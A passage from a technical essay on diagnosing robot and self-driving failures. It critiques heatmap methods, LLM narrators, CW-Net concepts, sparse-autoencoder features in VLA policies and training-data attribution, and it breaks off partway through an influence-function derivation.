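Even a method that runs the network can produce results that depend on its own settings. The best-known evidence comes from outside robotics. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, took one picture that an image classifier labelled "matchstick" with a probability of 53.5%. They applied four explanation methods, changed one common setting of each, and got twelve different heatmaps. LIME's heatmap changed when they altered only the random seed that decides which patches to grey out. Khan and Olds cite this result in their case against current methods, although at one point they describe the twelve explanations as different predictions, when the prediction was the same throughout.

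Bansal and colleagues also tested a method that slides a blank square across the image and records how much the classifier's confidence drops. When a tennis ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels produced an empty heatmap, because covering a small part of the ball hardly affected the classifier. An investigator who chose a small square could conclude that nothing in the image mattered.

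Average scores hide much of this variation. Bansal and colleagues found that a method's mean accuracy over the whole dataset could stay steady while individual explanations changed. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' tests, dimming the lights changed individual kitchen episodes but not the success rate. This is a problem for an investigator, who has only one failure to explain. Bansal and colleagues also found that techniques for cleaning up noisy heatmaps made the maps of two different classifiers look more alike, so making a heatmap clearer can also make it less faithful to its classifier.

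Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each case and compared the lists of most important features. Their similarity score is the number of features that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of four features with three in common score 3/5, or 0.6.

SHAP returned the same list every time on data with ten features, because by default it tries every combination when there are about eleven features or fewer. With more features it samples combinations at random, and its lists varied on datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features. Amparore and colleagues conclude that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME. They used tables of medical and personality data. Camera images divide into far more than eleven patches, so SHAP would probably have to sample there too.

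A repeatable explanation can still be unfaithful. In one example, SHAP listed the same features every time, but its linear model matched the classifier's behaviour on nearby cases with a score of 0.375, against 0.762 for LIME. This measure favours LIME, however, because LIME fits its model to nearby cases.

Some heatmaps of current robot policies may still be reliable, but an engineer should check them by repeating the method with several seeds and patch sizes, and distrust any feature that appears in only some of the runs. She should then remove the remaining features and see whether the policy's action changes. Bansal and colleagues use a version of this last test, called deletion, which blanks out the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls.

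### Explanations that help people restart a robot

Few homeowners could use a heatmap, and someone whose robot has stopped mostly wants it to start again. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested whether a one-sentence explanation helps untrained people work out what went wrong and what to do about it. In their simulation, a one-armed robot tried to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, following a plan of named steps such as detecting the object, finding a grasp and lifting. They combined five objects with six causes of failure to make 30 failures, each with one cause and one remedy.

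They divided the participants into five groups. The first got no explanation, and the second learned only which action had failed ("Robot could not find the object"). The third also learned the context, such as the object being hidden from view. The fourth learned the failed action and the last step the robot had completed, and the fifth got all of this information. Everyone first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with their group's explanation, if any.

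Das and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who had made no mistakes in the first round, which left 13 to 15 in each group. People given explanations with context improved more at identifying the cause than those given no explanation ($p = 0.0012$) or explanations without context ($p = 0.014$). They also did better at choosing a remedy than those given no explanation ($p = 0.007$). Adding the last completed step helped people identify causes, but its overall effect on the choice of remedy was not significant ($p = 0.25$).

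The researchers then trained a small network to write the fullest type of explanation from the robot's recorded state, including its position, speed and the status of each step. They trained it on the kitchen and tested it in a simulated office, where ten trained versions produced exactly the right sentence 81.81% of the time on average. In a second study with 41 participants, the best version's sentences helped people identify causes ($p = 0.0005$ against no explanation). The improvement in choosing remedies was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.06$).

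Das and colleagues conclude that the generated sentences are just as effective as sentences written by hand. They base this on finding no significant difference, but groups of 12 to 15 people could easily miss a moderate one. They had also picked the best version by its performance in the same office simulations they then used in the study. The evidence that context helps people find the cause is fairly strong, but the claim of equal effectiveness needs a larger trial.

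The network's mistakes show why an explanation has to match the actual cause of a failure. The network sometimes attributed failures caused by controller errors to an object being too far away. A user who believed this would move the object instead of fixing the controller. Das and colleagues could detect such mistakes because they had caused every failure themselves and so knew the correct explanation, which nobody would have in a real kitchen.

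Their method also relies on the named steps. When the detection step fails, the robot's state contains a marker for that failure, which the explanation can use. A VLA that maps images directly to movements may have no detection step to mark, so an explanation of its failures would need another source.

### Language models as narrators

Some researchers use language models to give a robot's reasons. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), one model captions the robot's camera image, other software summarises a heatmap, and a language model turns the caption and summary into a short sentence about the robot's view. The language model's instructions are to begin with "I see" and to "end with a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice".

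Those instructions contain the caption and the heatmap summary but not the robot's route, so the robot could announce a detour to the left while turning right. Even when it announces the correct direction and correctly reports a chair ahead, that doesn't show that it turned because of the chair.

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) closes part of this gap by generating explanations from the image and the robot's predicted path. The explanation can then be right about where the robot is going, but the reason it gives may still be a guess from the image. Suppose a reflection causes a false lidar reading in the empty space beside a chair, and the robot steers around that space. A model given only the image and the path would probably name the chair as the reason, since nothing else is visible.

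The way researchers score such narrators determines what a high score means. Das and colleagues required an exact match with a target sentence, which works when there are only a few possible sentences. For free text, a person or another model has to compare the explanation with a reference description. If someone wrote the reference after watching a video, a high score shows that the narrator and the viewer agree about what happened. Measuring faithfulness requires a reference based on an experiment, such as one where researchers introduce a fault on purpose or make a change that eliminates the failure.

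For some VLAs, a natural description of the robot's behavior could be very misleading. OpenVLA-OFT completed tasks when Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, and $\pi_{0.5}$ completed tasks in *LIBERO-VPro* when the targets were hidden. In both cases, a narrator would very likely have reported that the robot had found the requested object and picked it up. That description would fit the video, but OpenVLA-OFT's actions hardly depended on the request, and $\pi_{0.5}$'s hardly depended on seeing the object.

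### Reasons written before the action

Some driving and robot models write out their reasoning before they act, such as "the signal is green, so cross" before the motor command. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text exists before the command and may influence it. But the text can also match the action every time without influencing it.

Let $r$ be the text that the model writes after receiving observation $o$, so that

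$$r = \rho(o), \qquad a = \pi(o, r).$$

The observation can affect the action $a$ directly or through the text that states the reason. If it affects the action only directly, the text and the action may still agree because both come from the same image. Counting how often they agree therefore can't show that the stated reason caused the action.

An engineer can test each route separately. First, she keeps the image and the random seed, replaces the text with "the signal is red, so wait", and runs the rest of the model. If the robot still crosses, the original wording wasn't necessary for the crossing. She then restores the text and changes the signal in the image. If the command changes, the image affects it by a route other than the written reasons.

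Neither result is conclusive alone. If the green signal and the text were each enough to make the robot cross, changing only one would have no effect, as with the lightning and the arsonist's match, so she would have to change both. The model may also never have been given a text that contradicts its image, so its output in that case may differ from its usual behaviour.

Text that does affect the action is useful to an investigator because it restores some of the readable messages that older, modular robots passed between their parts. If the Tallinn robot had logged "the signal is green" before it crossed, and tests showed that the crossing depended on those words, Starship would know that the mistake came before the decision to cross, but it would still have to find out why the network wrote "green".

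### When a useful explanation is enough

An explanation can help someone recover from a failure even if it doesn't identify what the policy responded to. Suppose a household robot's policy has learned to reach for the spot where pans stood in its training data. The robot misses a pan and reports that the pan is too far away. Its owner pushes the pan closer, happens to move it onto that spot, and the robot lifts it. The remedy worked, so she has no reason to doubt the explanation. The next day she leaves the pan within easy reach but in a new place, and the robot misses it again.

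One can reasonably defend such an explanation, because the owner wants her robot to work, finds out at once if the advice fails, and loses only a minute if it does. An accurate account of the network's weights would help her less. But she needs the explanation to identify the right remedy, which is why Das and colleagues reject the free-form justifications that earlier researchers had generated for a game-playing program. A robot that can't reach an object may look exactly like one that can't detect the object in its camera image, but the two failures need different remedies.

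The defence is much weaker when people use the explanation for more than the immediate repair. An engineer who believed the pan was too far away would record new demonstrations with distant pans, although the policy actually needed demonstrations with pans in unfamiliar places. An accident investigator has no later attempt to reveal the mistake. People who work beside the robot use its explanations to predict what it will do next, and Weber and Wermter warn that generalising from one local explanation could be catastrophic.

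The engineer could test the announced reason by varying the pan's distance and its position separately. She has to run such a test because the policy is opaque and, unlike Uber's braking software, has no written rule to compare with the robot's announcement. In most homes, though, nobody would have saved the images or noted where the pan stood, so she could not even set up the test.

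## Reading what the policy represented when it failed

An engineer who can run a network can also record its activity, the numbers each layer computes between observation and action. Some of these numbers rise and fall with conditions people can name, such as "close to a cyclist", and a condition matched to activity in this way is called a concept. A log of the concepts active before a failure would be evidence about the network itself, whereas a sentence written from the camera image may only describe the scene.

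People can make three claims of increasing strength from such a log. The weakest is that a feature (a number or pattern inside the network) was active during the failure. A stronger claim is that the policy acts through the feature, so changing the feature changes what the robot does. The strongest is that the feature caused this failure, so the robot would have succeeded if the feature had been different. Each claim can be true when the next one is false. A car's fuel gauge reliably follows the fuel level, but pushing the needle to "full" doesn't make the car go further. The car does run on fuel, but it may have stopped today because of a flat battery.

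### Concepts built into a driving network

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, put named concepts inside the network that plans a self-driving car's path. Their method is the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, and Nature published a later version of the paper in September 2026. The original planner, from the self-driving company Motional, works like this:

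1. Other software describes the scene as a set of objects, together with a map and the route.
2. The planner proposes several candidate paths.
3. For each path $i$, it computes $z_i$, a list of numbers that describes the path in that scene.
4. A final layer turns $z_i$ into a score, which is higher the more the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score.

CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones:

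$$c_i = C(z_i), \qquad r'_i = R'(c_i).$$

The concept classifier $C$ gives a probability for each of several concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The new scoring layer $R'$ computes the path's score $r'_i$ from those probabilities alone. Kenny and colleagues trained $C$ on scenes labelled by type and trained $R'$ to prefer the same paths as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

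In CW-Net, the scene can affect a path's score only through the concept probabilities, which are the actual inputs to the planner's last step. A commentary added afterwards plays no part in the decision, and when a reason is written out before the action, the image can still affect the action directly. LIME and SHAP only estimate from outside what a network responded to. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Tomov, a Motional engineer and co-author of the CW-Net paper, calls explanations like CW-Net's "causally faithful".

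That guarantee applies to the classifier's numbers, but it doesn't ensure that the concept names attached to them are right. When the researchers compared the classifier's output with labelled scenes it hadn't trained on, its average precision was 23% and its average recall was 77%. So it found most instances of a concept, but on average fewer than a quarter of its detections matched the label. Its mean accuracy was 54%. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that a training set of 130 million scenes lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately. The preprint's figures don't support that claim, though the figures in the published version may be better.

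Poor precision matters because the training also rewarded CW-Net for copying the planner's choices. If drivers brake in most scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", the number with that name could come to mean something closer to "brake here". The score would still depend on that number, but its name would mislead anyone reading the display.

The explanations also describe the planner with its new layers, not the original one. In simulation, the two planners' average scores differed by less than 1% on every measure of driving performance, but they could still choose different paths in a particular scene. An investigator who added CW-Net to a planner after a crash would first have to check that the modified planner still made the choice that led to the crash.

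### A cone, some parked cars and a cyclist

The researchers put CW-Net on a real car and tested it on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. A display showed the concept probabilities for the path the car had chosen.

At one location the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the display showed that the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead, which suggested a different cause. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place, with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept probability.

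The counterfactual rerun on a real car, with the cone removed, shows that the stop didn't depend on the cone. Kenny and colleagues say it also confirms that the planner stopped because it wrongly detected a stopped vehicle. The evidence for this is good but less direct. The stopped-vehicle concept was active at the right moment, and concepts determine the scores by design, but the rerun changed only the cone. To test the concept itself, an engineer could lower its probability to its value on an empty road, recompute the score of every candidate path and see whether the planner still chooses to stop.

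She would need the numbers for the rejected paths too. The car stops because the stopping path scores higher than the others, so a high probability for the chosen path explains little if the probability was just as high for the rejected paths. Even if the test traced the stop to this concept, she wouldn't know what made the planner detect a vehicle on an empty road. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't show why it matches a scene to a concept.

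In another test, the car repeatedly stopped shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was responsible, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked cars, the probability of that concept fell and the car set off again. This resembles the cone case, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers used a variant in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner and had no effect on its choice. The display could show only that the concept was active. The car's response to being moved is better evidence that the parked cars mattered, though the move also changed its position relative to everything else nearby.

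The cyclist tests are the most instructive, because the car stopped for the cyclist every time even though the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. Separate rule-based safety software had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

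A low probability alone could not have shown this, because the planner might have stopped for the cyclist through some other concept, such as "close to another vehicle", or the classifier might have missed a cyclist that the rest of the planner had taken into account. The researchers traced the stop by examining the paths the planner chose and identifying the software that had overridden it. In these tests the cause lay outside the network that CW-Net explains, although Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking.

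All of this work used an earlier experimental planner. Tomov says it performed competitively but had notable gaps that CW-Net could help to explain. That made it a sensible choice for testing explanations of failures, but the results don't show how often Motional's current planner makes such mistakes, or whether CW-Net would find them.

### What the explanations did for people

Kenny and colleagues then recreated the three situations online for 120 people. In the control half of the study, people saw a generic explanation instead of CW-Net's. Everyone rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones ($p < 0.001$), a large difference compared with the spread of the answers.

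This shows that the explanations led people to drop a wrong belief. But a false explanation that blamed, say, a pothole might have lowered agreement with the driver just as much, so the ratings are poor evidence that people came to understand the car. Asking people to predict the car's behaviour is a better test, because their predictions can be checked against what the car does next. MIT News reports that CW-Net significantly improved such predictions in larger online studies that used driving situations from Las Vegas. To be useful, an accurate prediction must also come in time for a person to act on it, and The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that the insight has not yet been shown to come early enough for reliable intervention.

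### Finding features in a network that has no named concepts

People choose CW-Net's concepts and label scenes with them before training starts. A VLA usually has no layer of predefined concepts, so researchers have to look for concepts in the internal activity that training produced. Single numbers in that activity are hard to interpret because of superposition, in which the network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number helps represent several of them.

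A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this mixing by rewriting the policy's internal activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Ahmed and colleagues use one in MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), a method for detecting a VLA's failures and describing them with named concepts.

Let $x$ be the list of numbers at one position in one layer of the policy. A position corresponds to a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or part of the coming action. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $u_i$ of length one and a strength $\alpha_i(x)$, which is zero when the feature is off. The autoencoder rebuilds $x$ by adding up the active directions,

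$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\,u_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and $m$ is the number of features. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x).$$

The first term penalises error in reconstructing $x$. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active.

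For example, suppose $x = (3, 4)$ and $b = 0$. Two features along the axes can rebuild $x$ with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. One feature in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ can rebuild it with strength 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. If this activity recurs whenever the gripper is near a bowl, training tends to give it its own feature. Nothing in the loss refers to grippers or bowls, so someone still has to find out what the feature means.

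The OpenVLA layer that Ahmed and colleagues studied has 4,096 numbers at each position. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features, of which about 40 to 50 were on at a time. On one group of tasks, the autoencoders' reconstruction of the layer's activity missed 22% of the variance at unfamiliar starting positions. No later step of the method can detect what the policy computed with the missing part.

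### Giving a feature a name

In earlier work, a person usually looked at the moments when a feature was strongest and wrote down what those moments had in common. This is quick, but a person can easily see a pattern in a dozen pictures that doesn't hold in the next hundred. Ahmed and colleagues instead fixed a list of concepts before they examined any activity. State concepts, such as "bowl grasped", describe the present, and decision concepts, such as "gripper closing next", describe the coming action. The simulator recorded when each concept was true.

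A feature can take a concept's name if it passes three checks:

- The concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires (precision).
- The feature fires at least 5% of the times the concept is true (recall).
- The feature has fired at least 50 times.

If several concepts qualify, the feature takes the name of the one with the highest recall. The researchers also try four thresholds for how strongly a feature must activate to count as firing. Suppose a feature fires 200 times, and the gripper is about to close in 186 of those cases, so the feature's precision is 93%. If the gripper is about to close 1,000 times in the data, the feature's recall is 18.6%, and it can be named after gripper closing.

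The researchers then test the name on separate episodes, with the name and threshold unchanged. It must pass the same checks, with firings in at least five episodes and no more than half of all firings from any one episode. For OpenVLA, these episodes included unfamiliar starting positions and a task that no earlier step had used. Names for both states and decisions passed, but none did for the network's own neurons or for the features of an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA.

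This is strong evidence that the features track their concepts outside the data used to name them. However, the recall threshold is low, so a feature named "gripper near the bowl" could be inactive for 95% of the moments when the gripper was near the bowl, which makes its inactivity hard to interpret.

### A gripper that closes short of the bowl

Ahmed and colleagues' main example is a robot arm that should pick up a black bowl but closes its gripper before reaching it. A person watching can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or started to close too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active and the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports an early decision to close. If both features were active before the gripper reached the bowl, an engineer would have more reason to suspect that the policy misjudged the bowl's position.

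To detect a failure, MIND tracks five numbers for each named feature. One records whether the feature is on now. Three record the share of frames in which it was on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and the fifth records how often it has recently switched on or off. An alarm combines all of these into one score,

$$s = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is one of the tracked numbers and $w_j$ is its weight. The researchers set the weights by training the alarm to separate frames from successful episodes from frames recorded after a failure had begun. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

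Because the score is a weighted sum, its distance from the average score on successful frames, $\bar{s}$, splits exactly into one part for each tracked number:

$$s-\bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j-\bar{z}_j).$$

Here $\bar{z}_j$ is the usual value of $z_j$ in successful episodes. The table applies this to the bowl with invented figures.

| Tracked number | Weight | Usual value | Value now | Contribution |
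|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gripper closing next", share of last 16 frames | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| "Gripper near the bowl", share of last 16 frames | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Bowl grasped", share of last 64 frames | −3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| "Arm moving down next", switching rate | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 4. If an average successful frame scores −3, this one scores 1. MIND adds up the contributions of features that share a name, ranks the concepts, and gives the result to a language model, which writes a short note. The model's prompt allows it to mention only concepts in the record.

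The split is exact, unlike the approximation that LIME fits around a network, but it explains why the alarm's score rose, not why the robot failed. In the example, "bowl grasped" contributes most because its feature never activated. But the robot never grasped the bowl, so the feature's inactivity is probably a result of the failure rather than its cause.

In a real OpenVLA episode with a black bowl, the alarm sounded 32 steps after the failure began. Thirty per cent of the evidence came from the decision to close the gripper and 13% from a forward movement. The largest share, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but were inactive in this episode. An engineer can learn little from that except that something was unusual.

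MIND's notes are also overconfident when no feature for a concept came on. They record that the policy did not represent the concept, but the policy may have represented it in activity that the named features miss. On the physical robot, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained with labels) could read every concept from the network's activity, while the named features covered only some of them. A safer note would be "No named feature for the bowl came on."

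### Clamping a feature to see whether the arm moves

A feature that reliably follows an action might reflect the action without influencing it. Researchers can test for influence by clamping the feature, or holding its strength at a fixed value while the robot runs. Ahmed and colleagues clamped single features of OpenVLA at 1.5 times the largest strength they had recorded and let the simulated arm continue.

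Each test measured the share of steps in which the arm's command matched the direction the concept's name predicted. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, the clamp raised this share from 0–25% to 92–100%. In one group of tasks, the unclamped arm never moved in a particular sideways direction, but with one feature clamped it did so in 97% of steps and ended up 20 centimetres away after twenty steps. Clamping other features equally hard, or pushing the activity equally far in a random direction, never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points. The two weaker results were both for moving down, where the share rose from about 35% to 68% for one and 54% for the other.

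These tests show that the clamped features can change OpenVLA's actions, but the features were clamped at strengths above any they reach in ordinary operation. A feature that moves the arm when clamped at 1.5 times its normal maximum may have little effect at the strength it had during a failure.

The fourteen concepts are also all movements or turns of the arm. They don't include closing the gripper or being near the bowl, so the clamping tests don't directly support the diagnosis in MIND's main example.

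On $\pi_{0.5}$, the clamps moved the simulated arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Without a clamp, the arm moved in the $+x$ direction on 36% of steps. Clamping a feature named for $+x$ cut this to 6%, while clamping random features gave 48%. Clamping a feature that tracked movement in the opposite direction, but too loosely to be named, raised the share to 100%, and the robot then failed every task.

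Ahmed and colleagues say that the features' names are still right, which seems reasonable, since the features predicted the movement accurately. They found the same reversal in directions fitted using labels, and conclude that it comes from how $\pi_{0.5}$ encodes its decisions. But although the $+x$ feature predicts movement toward $+x$, it pushes the arm the other way, so an engineer who saw it active before a collision and concluded that it had pushed the arm toward $+x$ would be wrong.

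The clamping tests in MIND all took place in simulation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports similar results on a physical robot arm. Its method finds directions inside OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ that correspond to concepts such as speed, and changes the arm's behaviour by adjusting those directions while the policy runs. This supports the claim that some readable features affect what policies do outside simulation too, but being able to change a robot's behaviour doesn't identify what went wrong in an earlier run.

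### How well the features detect and identify failures

The table compares MIND's named features with an alarm that uses the network's full activity without naming any features. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Policy and task | Named features | Full activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated, Spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
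| OpenVLA, simulated, Object tasks | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, simulated, Goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, simulated, four tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, physical, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, physical, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The figures of 0.991 and 0.988 are tied, since they differ by much less than the uncertainty in each. At its chosen threshold, the alarm caught 99% of the 77 failures using the named features and 95% using the full activity. The median delay after a failure began was 10 steps with the named features, compared with 25 with the full activity. False alarms fell from 6% to 3%, a difference of only two or three of the 88 successful episodes.

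The result is still useful because restricting the alarm to named features did not reduce its accuracy. However, the best detection score on $\pi_{0.5}$, 0.991, came from a tree-based alarm, which sorts episodes through a series of yes-or-no questions instead of adding up weighted numbers. The exact split into contributions therefore doesn't apply to it.

On the physical robot, the standard alarms in the table can't be distinguished from guessing. The robot failed 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. The best of several other alarms, whose designs the researchers had fixed in advance, reached 0.84 on the stove task. It caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successes. The best of them on the cup task reached 0.70, with an interval that just included 0.5. Picking the best of several alarms on so few attempts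 makes both results look better than they probably are.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to the recordings. An operator stopped the physical robot about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure. In the OpenVLA simulations, episodes continued to a step limit, and about 65% of the frames showed it. To test whether the small number of physical attempts explained the difficulty, the researchers cut the simulated data to the same number of episodes, and the alarm still scored between 0.86 and 1.00. Stopping a robot promptly therefore removes much of the evidence that this method uses.

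Identifying the type of failure was harder than detecting that one had occurred. On OpenVLA, the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and motion matched MIND's record 85% to 89% of the time, but its note gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A simple rule applied to the same record was right in 16. The note was right for three of the eight failures that the researchers could score on the physical stove task, and for four of ten on the cups task.

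The notes are therefore fairly faithful to the record, but the record often doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a list of concepts that lacks the stages needed to tell the types apart. A longer list could help, but one common mistake on the stove task had another source. Features for holding the lid fired briefly even when the robot never grasped it, so failures to pick up the lid were recorded in the notes as failures to place it.

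### Whether most features belong to a few episodes

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, were less optimistic about how far features generalise. They found features for movements and for meanings, and showed by steering that some influence the robot's behaviour. But many features responded only to a few episodes or scenes, and they call these memorised. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann's team classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in two hundred on OpenVLA.

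Swann and colleagues sorted features by measuring how many episodes a feature appears in, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strongly. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measures and defines memorised features as ones that capture specific patterns, such as a single episode, a single object or a short fragment of a movement.

Ahmed and colleagues reply that the result depends on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged the activity at all positions in a frame before training their autoencoder, which could easily hide a feature that is active only where the network prepares its next action. They also had a person name each feature by inspecting episodes, but did not test the names on new ones. MIND keeps the positions separate and tests every name, and it finds many features that pass.

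The reply shows that general features exist in useful numbers, but not that most features are general. On OpenVLA, between 28 and 59 features kept their names at unfamiliar starting positions, depending on the group of tasks. That is at most about one in 280 of the 16,384 features, which is no higher than the share that Ahmed and colleagues attribute to Swann's team. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a perfectly general feature gets no name in MIND if its concept isn't on the list. But both fit a network with a few general features among thousands of others. A direct test would average the positions, as Swann and colleagues did, while keeping the rest of MIND the same, but Ahmed and colleagues' paper doesn't include that comparison.

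Memorised features may be as important as general ones to someone investigating a failure. If a policy reaches for the spot where a can stood in its training data, the cause might be a feature tied to those episodes. MIND's alarm reads only named features, so it would leave that one out. Swann and colleagues also report that training a policy further on a small dataset increases memorisation, while larger datasets encourage general features. If an owner adapts a robot to one kitchen with a few dozen demonstrations, its policy could therefore be especially hard to describe with a standard list of concepts.

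### Testing whether a feature caused the failure

The naming tests show when a feature is active, and the clamping tests show that some features can move the arm. But no experiment on MIND shows that an early decision to close the gripper caused a robot to miss the bowl. To trace a particular failure to a feature, an engineer would have to rerun that episode with the feature changed.

In a simulator, she could repeat the failed episode with the same starting state and random seed, but hold the "gripper closing next" feature at zero until the gripper reached the bowl. If the robot then lifted the bowl, the failure would seem to have depended on the early decision. Given what happened with $\pi_{0.5}$, she would first have to check that this feature does control the gripper, and in which direction.

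One successful rerun would be weak evidence, though, because a change as small as dimmer light can also make a failed episode succeed. The engineer would need to suppress other features by the same amount, one at a time, and see whether those reruns succeeded as often. She should also suppress the original feature in successful episodes to check that the robot doesn't just do better whenever it closes its gripper later.

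If the robot missed the bowl again, the feature could still have caused the original failure, because another feature might have closed the gripper once the first was suppressed. Policies probably contain such backups, since several of MIND's features often share one name. She might have to suppress all the features with the same name at once.

The policy's opacity makes this investigation difficult even with perfect records. The engineer has to guess which features to change, the autoencoder misses part of the policy's activity, and a feature's name may describe it poorly. On a physical robot, missing records and unrepeatable conditions would usually stop her sooner.

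If she traced the missed bowl to an early decision to close the gripper, she could explain the failure to the robot's owner in one accurate sentence. To find out why the policy had learned to close it there, she would still have to look at the training data.

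## Tracing a failure back to training examples

The engineer who traced the missed bowl to an early decision to close the gripper may still have every demonstration the policy learned from, but can't tell from the policy's weights which ones taught it to close early. At each training step, the optimiser uses a small batch of examples to adjust almost every weight slightly, and the finished network stores only the combined result of these adjustments.

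Even a complete log of the weight updates made during training wouldn't be enough to identify which examples caused a failure. Each update depended on the weights at that moment, which earlier examples had shaped, so leaving out one early demonstration would have changed all the later updates too.

### Retraining without each demonstration

The direct way to apply the but-for test to training data is to remove one demonstration, retrain the network, and see whether the robot still fails. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining.

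In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the VLA $\pi_0$ (trained it further on a new task), and each run took about 15 hours on two graphics cards. One of their datasets contains 160 demonstrations. Repeating the fine-tuning with each demonstration left out in turn would take 2,400 hours, or 100 days, on the same machine. Testing each resulting policy 25 times on the robot would add 4,000 trials.

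The engineer would also learn very little from one retraining per demonstration. Training starts from random numbers and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data produce different policies. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that this noise often outweighs the effect of removing one example. In an experiment with a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found almost no correlation between predicted and measured leave-one-out effects until the measurements were averaged over many random seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check on a small language model that took 2,550 training runs to cover 50 training examples with 50 seeds each. Using 50 seeds for each of the 160 robot demonstrations would take almost 14 years.

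Removing many examples at once gives a larger effect, but noise can still hide it. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained networks on random subsets of their data. For an image classifier, retraining on the same subset produced 3.43 times as much variance as changing the subset did. For two language tasks, the ratio was only 0.19 and 0.39. If $\lambda$ is this ratio and $R$ is the number of retrainings averaged for each subset, noise multiplies the measured correlation by $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. For the image data, even perfect predictions would have a measured correlation of only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset, and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues' correction for the noise cuts the number of retrainings by a factor of two to five, which helps research on these methods but would still leave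 the robot engineer with years of work.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a technique from statistics, the influence function, to estimate a training example's effect from a single trained network. Suppose training has found the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. The influence function estimates how $\theta$ would change if one example $z$ counted slightly more, by an amount $\varepsilon$.

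1. **The gradient of the training example.** The extra weight on $z$ pushes the network's weights with a force $\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$, where $\ell(z)$ is the loss on that example.
2. **The inverse curvature.** As the weights move away from the old minimum by $\Delta\theta$, the other examples push back with a force $H\Delta\theta$, where the curvature $H$ measures how sharply the average loss rises. The weights settle where the two forces cancel, so $\Delta\theta = -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$.
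3. **The gradient of the result.** If $f$ is the result of interest, such as the network's command in one situation, $\nabla_\theta f$ shows how much it changes as the weights move.

Multiplying these gives the influence of $z$ on $f$:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

Removing an example takes away its share of $1/n$ in the average, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-I(z)/n$.

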